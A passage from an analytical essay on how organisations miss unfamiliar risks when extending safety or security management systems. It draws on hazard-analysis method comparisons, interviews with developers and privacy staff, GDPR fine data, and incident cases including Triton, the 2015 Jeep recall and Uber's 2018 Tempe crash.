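was the lowest priority number of all 21 hazards. Software faults in switching between manual and automatic braking scored 80. The score of 1 for likelihood stood for a probability of 0.01 per cent, which is a bold estimate of what an attacker will do. Sulaman and colleagues mention this hazard as a case where the number is misleading. A company that worked only on the highest scores would have recorded the attack and then done nothing about it, which makes it an accepted risk and not a missed one.

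Only one analyst used each method, so the differences between the lists could come from the methods, the analysts or both. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, and the STPA analyst had about five years of research experience. Two analysts using the same method might also have produced lists that differed by a third. The comparison still gives good reason to doubt that any one method finds everything, even on a fairly simple system and without a deadline.

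### Methods adapted to security

Engineers have also extended these methods to cover cyberattacks. In *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory reviewed six methods, including FMEA and STPA, and asked specialists how the methods work in practice. The researchers found that hazard analysis often overlooks the possibility of someone causing a hazard through a computer.

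One reason they give is that analysts can think of a danger and then discard it. Engineers often discard a scenario that needs several independent events because a coincidence is so unlikely. They may also dismiss the failure of a very dependable safeguard as unrealistic. But an intruder can defeat several safeguards at once, as in the reactor example. If the engineers keep no record of the scenarios they discard, the attack becomes a missed risk.

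Wright and colleagues add that most methods do not specify how analysts should develop scenarios. Two companies can therefore follow the same method correctly and examine quite different dangers.

Sandia National Laboratories developed HAZCADS, a method for analyzing hazards in the digital controls of nuclear power plants. It keeps the plant's fault tree and adds unsafe commands identified with STPA. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) demonstrates the method on an imaginary system that supplies water to two steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor.

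A cut set is a combination of events that together cause the unwanted outcome, here the loss of the water supply. The ordinary fault tree produced 36 cut sets, all made up of non-digital hardware failures. Adding the unsafe commands raised the total to 256. Of these, 120 combined a hardware failure with an unsafe command, and 100 consisted only of unsafe commands.

The sevenfold increase sounds more dramatic than it is. The plant loses this water supply only if it loses both steam generators, and the totals are what one would expect if six hardware failures could disable each generator and STPA added ten unsafe commands for each:

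6 × 6 = 36

(6 + 10) × (6 + 10) = 256

On that reading, the analysts found 20 new events, which multiplied out to 220 new combinations. The number of cut sets is therefore a poor measure of how many additional events people noticed.

The 20 events could still matter a great deal. In 100 of the combinations, no hardware breaks, and the original fault tree contained none of those combinations. Williams and Clark also found that 8 of the system's 18 digital components played no part in losing the water supply, so a plant could concentrate its protection on the other 10. But they helped create the method and, like the researchers who studied the mine vehicles, did not compare the extended analysis with one done from scratch.

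Carmakers can similarly use *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015), which combines the industry's usual hazard analysis with Microsoft's STRIDE list. It also classifies how probable a threat is, so that engineers can decide how many countermeasures it needs. One of STRIDE's headings is spoofing, or pretending to be someone or something else, so an analyst who works through the list would be directly prompted to consider the false measuring device that only one of Sulaman's two analysts recorded.

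Adding STRIDE to an old hazard analysis gives people better prompts, but a good list of threats does not guarantee a thorough search. Riccardo Scandariato and colleagues at KU Leuven had teams of students apply STRIDE and compared their answers with those of experts. Most of the threats the students listed were genuine, but the students missed more threats than they found.

### The trial that is missing

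None of these studies compares analysts who start from an existing system with analysts who start fresh. The car experiment is the closest because the researchers changed only the list, but they measured people's estimates rather than which risks they found. The students in Stuttgart compared methods, and all of them began with an unfamiliar system and an empty form. The construction crews searched for real hazards at work, but that study did not compare starting from an existing register with starting from a blank one.

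The evidence so far supports quite well one part of the claim, that people tend to underestimate what their list leaves out, even when they are experts and even after a warning. It is much weaker evidence on whether an existing management system reduces the number of unfamiliar risks a team writes down, because the team also has weeks to think, colleagues to consult and knowledge of the business.

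The retailer that predicts pregnancy would make good material for a trial. Researchers could recruit people who run information security systems and ask them to find the privacy risks in its loyalty scheme. All of them would receive the same description of the scheme and the same list of privacy requirements. They would then work under one of three conditions, chosen at random:

- *Register first.* Participants also receive the company's security risk register and its list of controls, with most of them already marked "met".
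- *Fresh start.* Participants receive the same facts about the company's security, but in ordinary prose without the register's headings or marks.
- *Register later.* Participants start as in the fresh condition and receive the register halfway through.

The people with a fresh start need the prose description to learn about the company's encryption and backups. Without it, nobody could tell whether the headings or the missing facts had caused any difference between the groups.

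The independent panel that lists and sorts the risks in advance should use several methods, because each analyst of the braking system missed at least a quarter of the total they found together. If participants find a genuine risk that the panel overlooked, judges who do not know which condition it came from should add it to the list. Participants also need more than two hours, because an effect that appears in an afternoon might fade once they have had a night to think about the problem, or it might grow as they become attached to a form that is nearly full.

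The trial would need many more teams than any of the method comparisons had. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference:

teams per condition ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

Here d is the difference in the average number of unfamiliar risks found, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much teams in the same condition vary. Suppose there are ten unfamiliar risks and s is 2. Detecting a difference of three risks would take about 7 teams per condition, but detecting a difference of one would take 64. With only three reports per condition, as in Stuttgart, the smallest difference researchers could expect to detect would be between four and five risks out of ten.

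Few companies could supply 192 teams. A certification body or a professional association that trains security managers could recruit them over several courses by making the exercise part of the training. Testing individuals instead of teams would require fewer people, but companies usually do gap analyses in groups, where one member may ask about the coupons.

The condition in which participants receive the register halfway through has the most practical value, because it tests whether holding back the register works. To show that it does, these participants would have to find as many unfamiliar risks as people with a fresh start, and as many familiar ones as people who had the register from the beginning. If the unfamiliar risks drop out of the final list after participants receive the register, the delay would not be enough, and someone would have to keep those entries from being merged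 into the old headings.

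## Interviews with the people who do the work

People at work look for risks using what they have learned from training, colleagues and earlier projects, rather than a list chosen by researchers, as in an experiment. Interviewers can find out what people have learned by asking an open question, such as what privacy means, and noting what they leave out.

### Developers before the GDPR

*Privacy by designers* (Hadar, Hasson and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 27 software developers, conducted between March 2013 and February 2014, more than four years before the GDPR applied. Most were software architects, who decide how the parts of a large program fit together. They had 4 to 30 years' experience and worked in telecoms, healthcare, insurance and other fields.

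The interviewer asked what informational privacy is and how it differs from security. The researchers then sorted the answers using the Fair Information Practice Principles, an American list that largely overlaps with the GDPR's principles.

| Principle | Developers who brought it up when defining privacy |
|---|---|
| Security | Most |
| Confidentiality | Fairly many |
| Purpose | About half |
| Consent | A few |
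| Notice: telling people that you collect their data | One |
| Access: letting people see their data | One |
| Data minimisation | One |
| Correction of wrong data | None |

Most of the developers found it hard to say how privacy differs from security. They talked about passwords, hackers and leaks, so the threats they had in mind came mainly from outside the company. A developer with this view could easily overlook the pregnancy score that the retailer's own staff calculated from its records.

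The answers about purpose are surprising because purpose limitation has no counterpart in security. Some developers meant only that a company should not pass data to another company, which is close to confidentiality. But one expected a shop to use the details of an online purchase only to carry out the order, a rule that would forbid the pregnancy score. Nobody mentioned correcting wrong data, even though security managers already look after the integrity of records. So having a counterpart in security doesn't fully explain which principles the developers thought of. Some may have thought of purpose because, as customers, they had disliked how a shop used their data.

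People's definitions can also leave out things they know. When the interviewer showed the developers a list of ten privacy measures, all 27 said they knew and used encryption. The next most widely used measures let people see their own data, although only one developer had mentioned access when defining privacy. Hadar and colleagues suggest that developers may not connect these measures with privacy. This fits Russo and Kolzow's finding that people leave things out mainly because nothing brings them to mind.

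Eleven of the 27 interviewees had no example of a privacy measure from their own work. Of the other 16, three described measures built into a system's design, seven relied on settings and company rules, and six described defences against outside attackers. None of the 27 had questioned a system's basic architecture for the sake of privacy. Henderson and Clark would expect this of experienced engineers, who tend to adjust a system's parts without changing how the parts fit together.

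### Privacy officers and engineers

The law scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers, the executives in charge of privacy at large companies, and heard a much broader view of privacy. According to Waldman's summary in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the officers regarded the law as a minimum and said that notice, consent and security played only a limited part in their thinking. They described themselves as stewards of customers' data, whose job was to keep customers' trust as expectations changed.

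Waldman wanted to know whether this view reached the people who design products. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 technologists in the United States, and his article draws on the interviews with those who had worked for high-tech companies. Nine of them explicitly associated privacy with encryption, and several others talked about security or removing names from data. One engineer said many colleagues believed that "if I encrypt the data, it's private".

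Other technologists, particularly those who had risen to lead teams, thought privacy meant telling users what happens to their data so they can choose. A former Facebook employee described privacy as a choice between relevant and irrelevant adverts. He did not mention the tracking needed to make adverts relevant.

Both accounts can be true of the same company. The privacy officer writes the policy and talks to the board, but engineers build the product, so customers get the engineers' idea of privacy. Eleven of the technologists remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined their company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Many had never come across a checklist or assessment for privacy, although some of their employers were supposed to have one.

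Several former Google employees described a privacy team that checked products at the end of the design process. One recalled that the team wanted to know whether his work could be hacked, "and I told them no". The team's first two leaders had both come from computer security. The retailer's pregnancy score would pass a review like this, even if its privacy officer had written a policy that put customers' expectations first. But these are a few people's memories of 2010 to 2016, and Google has pointed to the size of its privacy team as evidence of its commitment.

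The two accounts may also differ because the interviewees came from different companies. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers known as leaders in their field, who probably worked for companies that took privacy unusually seriously. Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees, and he warns that they do not represent all designers. Settling the matter would require interviewing the privacy officer and the engineers at the same company about the same product.

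For *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams*, Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 362 people in 23 countries in early 2023. Those whose company had a privacy officer were more confident in its privacy and security measures. But having an officer was not significantly linked to carrying out privacy impact assessments or to the number of privacy breaches.

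The survey may have missed a real effect of having such an officer, since about 18 per cent of the managers and developers didn't know whether their company had one. But if officers raise confidence without changing much else, they could have the same effect as a column of truthful "met" entries in a gap analysis.

The result of a gap analysis may also depend on whom the analyst asks. If the analyst asks how the company limits the use of data, a privacy officer might produce a policy, and an engineer might describe the access controls. Both answers could be true, and the analyst could mark the requirement "met" based on either.

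### After the GDPR

The GDPR gave companies a strong reason to train their staff because it allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022), Iwaya, Babar and Rashid interviewed 30 people from 29 companies between August 2020 and January 2021. Their study is the closest comparison with the earlier interviews because they adapted the same questions.

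| | 2013–14 (27 people) | 2020–21 (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Described privacy as keeping data secure | Most | 18 |
| Described a workplace that supported privacy | 10 | 18 |
| Described a workplace that hindered it | 17 | 13 |

The last two figures for 2020–21 add up to 31, so at least one person described both kinds of experience.

Workplaces seem to have changed more than people's definitions of privacy. In the later group, 24 people had started a discussion about privacy at work, but only eight explained that privacy involves more than protecting data. Their most common worry was a leak, which 17 mentioned, while three worried about collecting too much data. The interviewers had asked only for their main concerns, so the others may also have been aware of the risk of collecting too much.

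The later group also used several of the ten listed measures more, including regular deletion of personal data. But Iwaya and colleagues found that companies usually deleted data to save on storage, not to protect privacy. Such a company may stop deleting data when storage gets cheaper, because nobody has recorded the privacy risk that deletion also reduced.

The GDPR is only one possible reason for these differences. Most of the people in the earlier group worked in Israel, while 21 of the 30 in the later group lived in Sri Lanka, Brazil or Australia. The later group also included people in more junior roles. All 30 volunteered for interviews that averaged nearly an hour, so they may have cared more about privacy than their colleagues.

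Prybylo and colleagues asked specialists in information security and privacy how they made sure that the company used data only for its intended purpose. About 30 per cent said they limited access to people who needed the data, and encryption was another common answer. One specialist would send encrypted files and tell the recipient to delete them after use.

None of this would stop the retailer's marketing analysts, who have permission to open the purchase records. About 32 per cent of the specialists relied on documentation, which could reveal a new use of data if staff had to write down why they wanted the data. The question had already drawn the specialists' attention to purpose, yet many proposed controls that only partly address it.

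The survey also found that about half of the managers and specialists defined privacy in terms of disclosing information, while developers and testers more often talked about who could gain access to it. Specialists mentioned "aggregation" more than others did. In the classification the researchers used, this means combining pieces of information about a person, as the retailer did. But Prybylo and colleagues describe aggregation as a way of making data anonymous, so it is unclear whether the specialists had noticed a risk or were describing a remedy.

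Only 14 per cent of respondents said their team had produced a privacy impact assessment, the retailer's best chance of catching the pregnancy score. Another quarter were unsure. The researchers found no regional differences in the use of these assessments. This is weak evidence that the GDPR had little effect, because a company in Ohio with customers in Germany may have to follow it too.

In *I'm all Ears!*, Alhazmi and Arachchilage (2021) asked developers how they would apply each of the GDPR's principles to an app that connects patients with doctors. Only three of the developers were in Europe. Some did not know the principles, and the rest did not know how to put them into practice.

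The exercise itself relied on security in places. To test the accuracy principle, the researchers asked how developers would approve new users and keep unauthorised people from tampering with records. Neither check would catch a doctor typing in the wrong allergy. The researchers also justified deleting old records by saying that less data would leak in a breach. That is a good reason, but it would not apply to a company sure it could prevent breaches.

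### Noticing a risk and being overruled

A developer who understands privacy may still build an intrusive product because the company wants it. Of the 27 developers whom Hadar and colleagues interviewed, 17 felt that their employer expected them to follow norms at odds with privacy. In many cases, these norms also contradicted the company's written policy. Teaching two of the developers more about privacy would not have changed much. One knew that the company should delete obsolete data and said it never did. The other sometimes wondered whether a use of data was legal but let the matter drop when told to.

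By a separate count, 17 of the 27 said dealing with privacy was not their responsibility, while six said it was. The researchers don't say how many people belong to both groups of 17. One developer would pass a privacy concern to the system's owner, a manager or the security department. The security department is a reasonable choice in a company with no privacy team, but its staff may be looking mainly for intruders.

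For *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed 12 people who design the screens and forms that users see. They chose designers who advocated privacy, finding five through articles the designers had published. Even in this group, most thought of privacy mainly as protecting data against unauthorised access and misuse, although one was also concerned about data being combined without users' consent.

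Designers who advocated for privacy had the most difficulty with colleagues who had more power and might put business goals or technical work first. The interviews show that noticing a risk is often not enough to get it dealt with. Because Yao and colleagues chose advocates to interview, their study does not measure how many designers notice privacy risks.

Being overruled seems to have been less common in the group interviewed in 2020 and 2021. Only two of the 30 said they lacked the power to make changes, and one person had resigned from a job over it. Other risks go unaddressed without ever being formally rejected. A programmer told Waldman that privacy was one of a thousand things to do and not essential to the company's success, "so it didn't get done".

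Suppose one of the retailer's engineers realises that the coupons could reveal a customer's pregnancy but keeps quiet because the marketing team is enthusiastic. The risk register would have the same gap if the engineer had never thought of the danger. The risk counts as missed in both cases, and researchers could tell the two cases apart only by interviewing the engineer.

Interviews have their own biases. It is less embarrassing to say "they overruled me" than "I never thought of it", so people may exaggerate how much they noticed. Hadar and colleagues acknowledge that faulty memory and self-serving answers could have affected their results. They also expect developers to pay less attention to privacy under the pressure of a real project than in an interview about privacy. Confidentiality agreements may have the opposite effect, by preventing people from describing a concern that their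 employer rejected.

### Whether a security background is to blame

None of these researchers compared their interviewees with similar people who had never worked with a security system, so it is hard to know how much of the emphasis on security comes from the job. Hadar and colleagues point out that earlier research found that ordinary users also often reduce privacy to security. Most of those users have presumably never seen a risk register. Everyone may have learned to think this way from news about stolen passwords. If so, a company that built a separate privacy system would hire people with the same habit.

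Waldman also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms, who offer a rough comparison. Their work included cybersecurity, but they approached privacy through statutes and decisions by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Almost all of them thought privacy meant giving people notice and choice. One said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC to read because nobody else did.

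A lawyer with this view might notice that the retailer's privacy policy doesn't mention pregnancy, which an engineer concerned with encryption could miss. But once the retailer had added a sentence about it, the same lawyer might see no further problem. People who don't approach privacy as a security problem still have assumptions about it, so a company that wants a fresh analysis of privacy risks needs to consider what its analysts' assumptions are.

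### Safety engineers and security specialists

Safety and security specialists often work on the same machinery, so each group can leave a risk to the other. BSI's *Technical Guide* (2025) draws on experts from both fields to describe 24 mistaken assumptions about such systems. For each one, it explains the danger, lists warning signs and suggests what to do. The guide is based on the experts' experience and gives no figures for how often people make each mistake.

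Safety experts may approve a system without consulting a security specialist. A plant manager who sees their signature might wrongly assume that it also covers security and cancel the security review. One warning sign is that security experts join the project much later than safety experts.

Each team may also wrongly assume that the other has done its job perfectly. BSI explains that teams working apart tend to do this because they cannot check each other's assumptions. Ladkin raised a similar objection to the idea of a "security environment", in which safety engineers take the security team's protections for granted. BSI recommends that teams write down such assumptions and test them together.

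Complying with a standard does not necessarily make a system secure, though some people assume it does. A company that follows a detailed standard exactly accepts whatever risk the standard's writers were willing to leave, and those writers may have had different equipment and attackers in mind. BSI therefore advises teams to check that requirements are relevant before copying them from elsewhere. This advice applies to a company that extends an old system.

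Investigators can also overlook honest mistakes by treating every problem as either a breakdown or an attack. In one of BSI's examples, a technician plugs a wireless adapter into a device to update it, then gets called away and leaves the adapter there. It gives an intruder a way in, but a safety team that lists only faults and a security team that lists only attackers could both miss it, because no part has failed and nobody has attacked the plant.

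The same habit can delay the response to a real attack, because a fault and an attack may have identical symptoms. An engineer who sees a pump stop may check the motor, the wiring and the power supply before considering that someone may have switched it off remotely. BSI recommends investigating all the explanations at the same time. Kasper's engineers needed similar advice when they kept blaming errors in wafer processing for the inaccuracy of their new machine.

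Interviewers could find out how often safety engineers and security specialists assume the other group has checked something, without mentioning that assumption. They could show both groups the same signed approval for a chemical reactor and ask each person separately what still needs checking before the plant starts up. If neither group mentions the connection between the control system and the safety system, each may think the other has already checked it.

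## What privacy penalties and safety incidents show

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Regulators and accident investigators can demand documents and computer logs, so their records may show more about what an organisation overlooked. But they usually investigate only after something has gone wrong or somebody has complained.

### Fines by type of violation

The law firm CMS keeps a public database of GDPR fines, the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) counts 2,685 fines with a known date and amount up to 1 March 2026, worth about €6.11 billion. By June, the Tracker listed 3,195 cases worth €6.31 billion, including some with incomplete details. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, put the total at €7.1 billion in January. A €746 million fine on Amazon, which a Luxembourg court annulled in March, probably explains most of the difference.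 CMS's total rose by only €488 million in a year that included a single fine of €530 million, which suggests that CMS has removed the Amazon fine.

CMS assigns each fine to one of nine types. The most common in 2026 was an insufficient legal basis, followed by violations of the general principles, then weak security. The totals below are based on the numbers and averages in CMS's *Executive Summary* (2025), which run up to March 2025.

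| Type of violation | Fines | Average | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient legal basis | 669 | €2.9 million | €1.9 billion |
| General principles | 644 | €3.8 million | €2.4 billion |
| Security | 418 | €2.0 million | €0.8 billion |

Security violations account for about a fifth of all GDPR fines by number and a seventh by value. Security is the part of the GDPR with the closest counterpart in an information security system, so these shares could mean that companies look after the familiar part of privacy and overlook the rest, though the figures alone don't establish this.

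However, the types are too broad to show this. CMS has no separate type for purpose limitation or international data transfers. It files purpose limitation violations with those of the other general principles. It put the transfer fines on Meta and TikTok under "legal basis" and the one on Uber under "general principles". Like the people in Russo and Kolzow's experiments, its lawyers had to choose the closest heading. Sorting the ten largest fines by subject gives a clearer picture.

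| Subject | Fines | Total | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers outside Europe | Meta €1.2 billion, TikTok €530 million, Uber €290 million | €2.02 billion | 48% |
| Other legal basis or general principles | Meta €405 million and €390 million, TikTok €345 million, LinkedIn €310 million | €1.45 billion | 34% |
| Security | Meta €265 million and €251 million | €516 million | 12% |
| Informing people | WhatsApp €225 million | €225 million | 5% |

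These ten fines make up more than two-thirds of the €6.11 billion, so a handful of decisions can change the ranking. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted the 2025 fines by type in *GDPR breaches led to over €1B in fines in 2025* (2026). Regulators imposed 97 fines for weak security, more than for any other type of breach, but these totalled just over €40 million. The 90 fines for an insufficient legal basis totalled €1.03 billion, all but about €25 million of it from four fines on TikTok, Google (twice) and the clothing retailer Shein. In 2024, fines for weak security had the highest total, mainly because of two fines on Meta.

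### What the companies knew

The largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion, is a poor example of a missed risk. The Irish regulator imposed it on Meta in 2023 for unlawfully transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice had already struck down two legal arrangements for such transfers, in 2015 and 2020, so Meta's lawyers almost certainly knew about the risk.

In 2025, the same regulator fined TikTok €530 million because it had not ensured that European users' data would have equivalent protection in China. Security management has no full equivalent of the rules on transferring data abroad. A company can encrypt the data and approve everyone who handles it, yet still break those rules because of the laws in the destination country. A hurried gap analysis could easily miss this. But a company of TikTok's size very probably had legal advice on transfers, in which case it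 knew about the risk and decided to go ahead.

Two smaller fines from early 2026, described in GDPRLocal's *Top 5 GDPR Fines in 2026* (2026), come closer. The UK regulator fined Reddit about £14.5 million for using data about children under 13 without a lawful basis and failing to do an impact assessment. If nobody assessed the risk, perhaps nobody recorded it, although Reddit's staff may have discussed it elsewhere. Saemann, Theis and colleagues (2022) examined 856 fines in *Investigating GDPR Fines in the Light of Data Flows* and found only 16 that involved a missing impact assessment.

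The other fine, €42 million, went to the French telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile. The French regulator objected to their security, to the notice they gave customers after a data breach and, as a separate violation, to how long they had kept data. The invented retailer's analyst, by contrast, marked retention "met" because the retailer had secure copies. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) says that breaches increasingly lead regulators to examine a company's wider practices.

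Future decisions may reveal more about what companies knew. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's fine partly because the regulator had not assessed whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, as EU case law requires. The court still confirmed the violations. To investigate intent, regulators will need minutes and e-mails, which are also the evidence needed to tell whether a company accepted a risk or missed it. A finding of negligence would not show which of these happened, because it can apply both to people who never thought of a problem and to people who thought of it and hoped it would not occur.

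### How regulators find out

The number of fines for a type of violation depends on three things:

fines = violations × share that regulators discover × share of those that they fine

Suppose companies commit 1,000 security failures and misuse data 1,000 times. Regulators hear of 600 of the failures and issue fines for 5 per cent of those, or 30. They hear of only 50 cases of misuse but issue fines for 40 per cent, or 20. Judged by fines alone, security failures would seem more common than misuse, although each happened 1,000 times.

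The shares do differ, because the GDPR requires companies to report most data breaches but not new uses of data. DLA Piper counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day over the year to January 2026, or about 160,000 in total. Compared with Surfshark's 97 security fines, that is roughly one fine for every 1,700 notifications, but nobody can calculate a similar figure for misuse.

Saemann and colleagues could identify what had started the investigation for 247 of the 856 fines they studied. In 111 of these cases, personal data had become public. Complaints by customers or employees started 61 investigations, complaints by companies 45, and the company's own breach notification 29. The researchers warn that compulsory reporting may exaggerate the share of breaches, and that people notice some violations more readily than others. For example, a customer knows when a shop ignores her request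 to stop sending adverts, but is unlikely to know that it has calculated a pregnancy score for her.

Regulators also choose what to look for. Spain's regulator has published 1,048 of the 2,685 fines, while others prefer to start with a warning or publish little. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reviews research which found that limited resources affected the UK regulator's priorities. In 2026, European regulators are jointly examining whether organisations tell people enough about how they use data. If fines for telling people too little rise in 2027, the most likely reason is that regulators were checking for it.

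The fines show that companies able to afford good security still break privacy rules that have no counterpart in security. They don't show how often this happens because nobody noticed the risk, or whether the companies had built their privacy programmes on a security management system.

### An attack mistaken for a fault

Accident investigations usually give more technical detail than penalty records. In 2017, intruders used the Triton malware against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) identifies the complex as Petro Rabigh. Much of what is known about the attack comes from Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who helped investigate it.

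One Saturday evening in June, when few staff were on duty, a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. Specialists from its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller on site and then in their laboratory, according to E&E News, which interviewed people involved and obtained unpublished documents. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. Gutmanis told a conference in 2019 that this investigation had covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). The investigation concluded that the controller had malfunctioned.

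On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again, though the operators saw nothing wrong on their screens. This time the problem affected six controllers, and engineers searched more widely. They noticed unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's control workstations, which staff normally kept apart. The company called in a team that included Gutmanis, who found the attack tools on an engineering workstation. The intruders had been inside the network so long that they had grown careless and left the tools there.

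The attackers probably did not mean to stop the plant. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to a failed check of the controllers' code, after which the safety system worked as designed. The attack was therefore discovered because the intruders made a mistake and the equipment failed safely. If the malware had worked better, the plant's records might still list the June shutdown as an equipment fault.

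Triton involved a known harm with a new cause. The plant's engineers and Schneider's specialists understood what an explosion could do and how a controller could break, and they examined the controller carefully. A security specialist would plausibly have found the intruders in June. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* reports Gutmanis's view that the intruders gained two more months in the network, during which they ran their programs several times.

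That judgement benefits from hindsight, because investigators in June had no earlier example of malware aimed at a safety system. Gutmanis arrived only after the second shutdown. He was also about to join a security company, so he had some reason to stress the missing security analysis. Schneider told CyberScoop that it had sent an engineer within four hours of the request for help and had cooperated fully, but it did not explain why nobody looked for an attack in June.

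The plant had also considered intruders before 2017. Gutmanis said its network was secure on paper but had a badly configured boundary between the office and the plant. The Triton malware could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in programming mode. The incident is therefore better evidence that engineers misread a warning than that the plant's original risk assessment left out cyberattacks.

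### A recall without a defect

In July 2015, security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile phone connection. They operated the air conditioning, radio and windscreen wipers, then shut off the engine on a highway, as Automotive Fleet reported. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, received their report on 20 July. Three days later, the manufacturer, FCA US (formerly Chrysler), announced a recall. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015) lists 1,416,376 vehicles.

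The company had known about the flaw for 18 months. FCA US (2015) wrote in a chronology for the regulator that an outside firm had found it in January 2014 during a penetration test. The radio had a communications port that accepted commands from anyone, and its firewall let external devices connect. The supplier began work on a fix at once, and new cars received the first improvements from July 2014. Owners of older cars received no update until July 2015, when the company released the software as a "product improvement".

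The chronology also shows why the flaw did not look like a safety defect. The company had no customer complaints, field reports or warranty claims about it, and knew of no accidents or injuries. Carmakers rely on such figures to find parts that break. A security vulnerability produces none of them until someone exploits it, so their absence revealed almost nothing about the danger. Even when the company agreed to the recall, its committee decided that the vulnerability was not legally a defect, and the official form listed the percentage of vehicles with the defect as 0.

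Like Triton, the Jeep case combines a familiar harm with a new cause, but it also shows a test result that did not hold in use. In a second chronology, FCA US (2015) acknowledged that it had not identified some of the radio's security problems when it first offered connected services. The company missed the risk at that point, but it had a record of the flaw from January 2014, so the delay after that looks more like an accepted risk. This interpretation depends largely on what the penetration testers wrote. If they mentioned the radio but not the engine, the company recorded a security problem but still missed the resulting safety problem.

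In this case, a fresh analysis did find the flaw, because the testers tried to break in instead of waiting for something to fail. Their findings still had to reach people who could order a recall, and those people judged the flaw by the old measures.

### A test car in working order

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor.

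NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 45 miles an hour, the car was then more than 110 metres away, and a car braking hard on a dry road can stop from that speed in about 30 metres. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, its design did not allow emergency braking and left the response to the operator. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

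This harm did not involve a component failure. ISO 21448 covers this kind of risk, but FMEA can easily miss it. An analyst who started from a pedestrian's death would plausibly ask what happens when people cross in the middle of a block, which is common in cities.

But Uber had apparently anticipated at least part of this. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations, which suggests that people recognised the risk and then handled it badly. The NTSB also found that Uber "did not adequately recognize" how far people stop paying attention when a task is mostly automated, which is closer to a missed risk. The operator was the main safeguard against the software's mistakes, but became less attentive each time the software drove well.

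Uber is also a poor example of a company misled by an old management system, because the NTSB criticised it for lacking both ways to assess risk and staff with a background in safety management. The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched both off while its own system was driving, without fully replacing them. A routine gap analysis that started from the Volvo's existing safety functions and identified what would replace each one might have caught this. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo functions available again.

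| Case | Missing counterpart | What the existing analysis covered | Would a fresh analysis have found the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, June 2017 | Known harm, new cause | Faults in the controller | Plausibly, if it included a search for intruders |
| Jeep | Known harm, new cause; zero failures taken as reassurance | Complaints, field reports and warranty claims | Yes, an outside test found the flaw in 2014 |
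| Uber | Harm without a fault; a safeguard weakened by the system it supervises | Some limits of the software, but with inadequate risk assessment | Plausibly, but so might a list of the Volvo's old safety functions |

### From cases to rates

Records of privacy penalties and safety incidents leave out the organisations that found a similar problem early and fixed it, so they cannot show how often organisations miss unfamiliar risks. Perrow made the same objection to disaster inquiries.

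Comparisons are even harder because extending old systems is common. Suppose 900 companies extend an existing system, 100 build a new one, and 2 per cent of each group miss a risk that later causes an accident. Then 18 of the 20 accidents would involve an extended system, even though extending it made no difference.

Near misses would provide many more cases, including organisations that escaped harm. Industrial plants already record when their safety systems shut something down. Researchers could take a random sample of shutdowns that engineers blamed on a faulty controller without finding the fault, and have security specialists re-examine the evidence. Most would probably be ordinary faults, but the share that were not would give an estimate of how often such shutdowns are misdiagnosed. The researchers would need to draw the sample soon after each shutdown, since plants may not keep the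 network records for long.

Data breach notifications are plentiful but less suitable for studying privacy. They concern failures of security, so a study based on them would leave out the pregnancy score for the same reason a security register does. Audits of randomly chosen companies would be better because auditors could ask about uses of data that nobody had complained about.

An audit can also give a rough estimate of the risks that nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For risks, the company's register is the first catch and a list from an independent team is the second. If A is the number of risks in the register, B the number on the team's list and C the number on both, the estimated total is

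A × B / C

The invented numbers below illustrate why auditors should do the calculation separately for risks that had a counterpart in the old system and risks that did not.

| Risks | Register (A) | Outside team (B) | On both (C) | Estimated total | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a counterpart | 30 | 20 | 18 | 33 | 1 |
| Without one | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 | 32 |
| All together | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 10 |

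An auditor who pooled all the risks would estimate that about 10 remained undiscovered, but estimating from each row separately gives about 33, nearly all of them unfamiliar.

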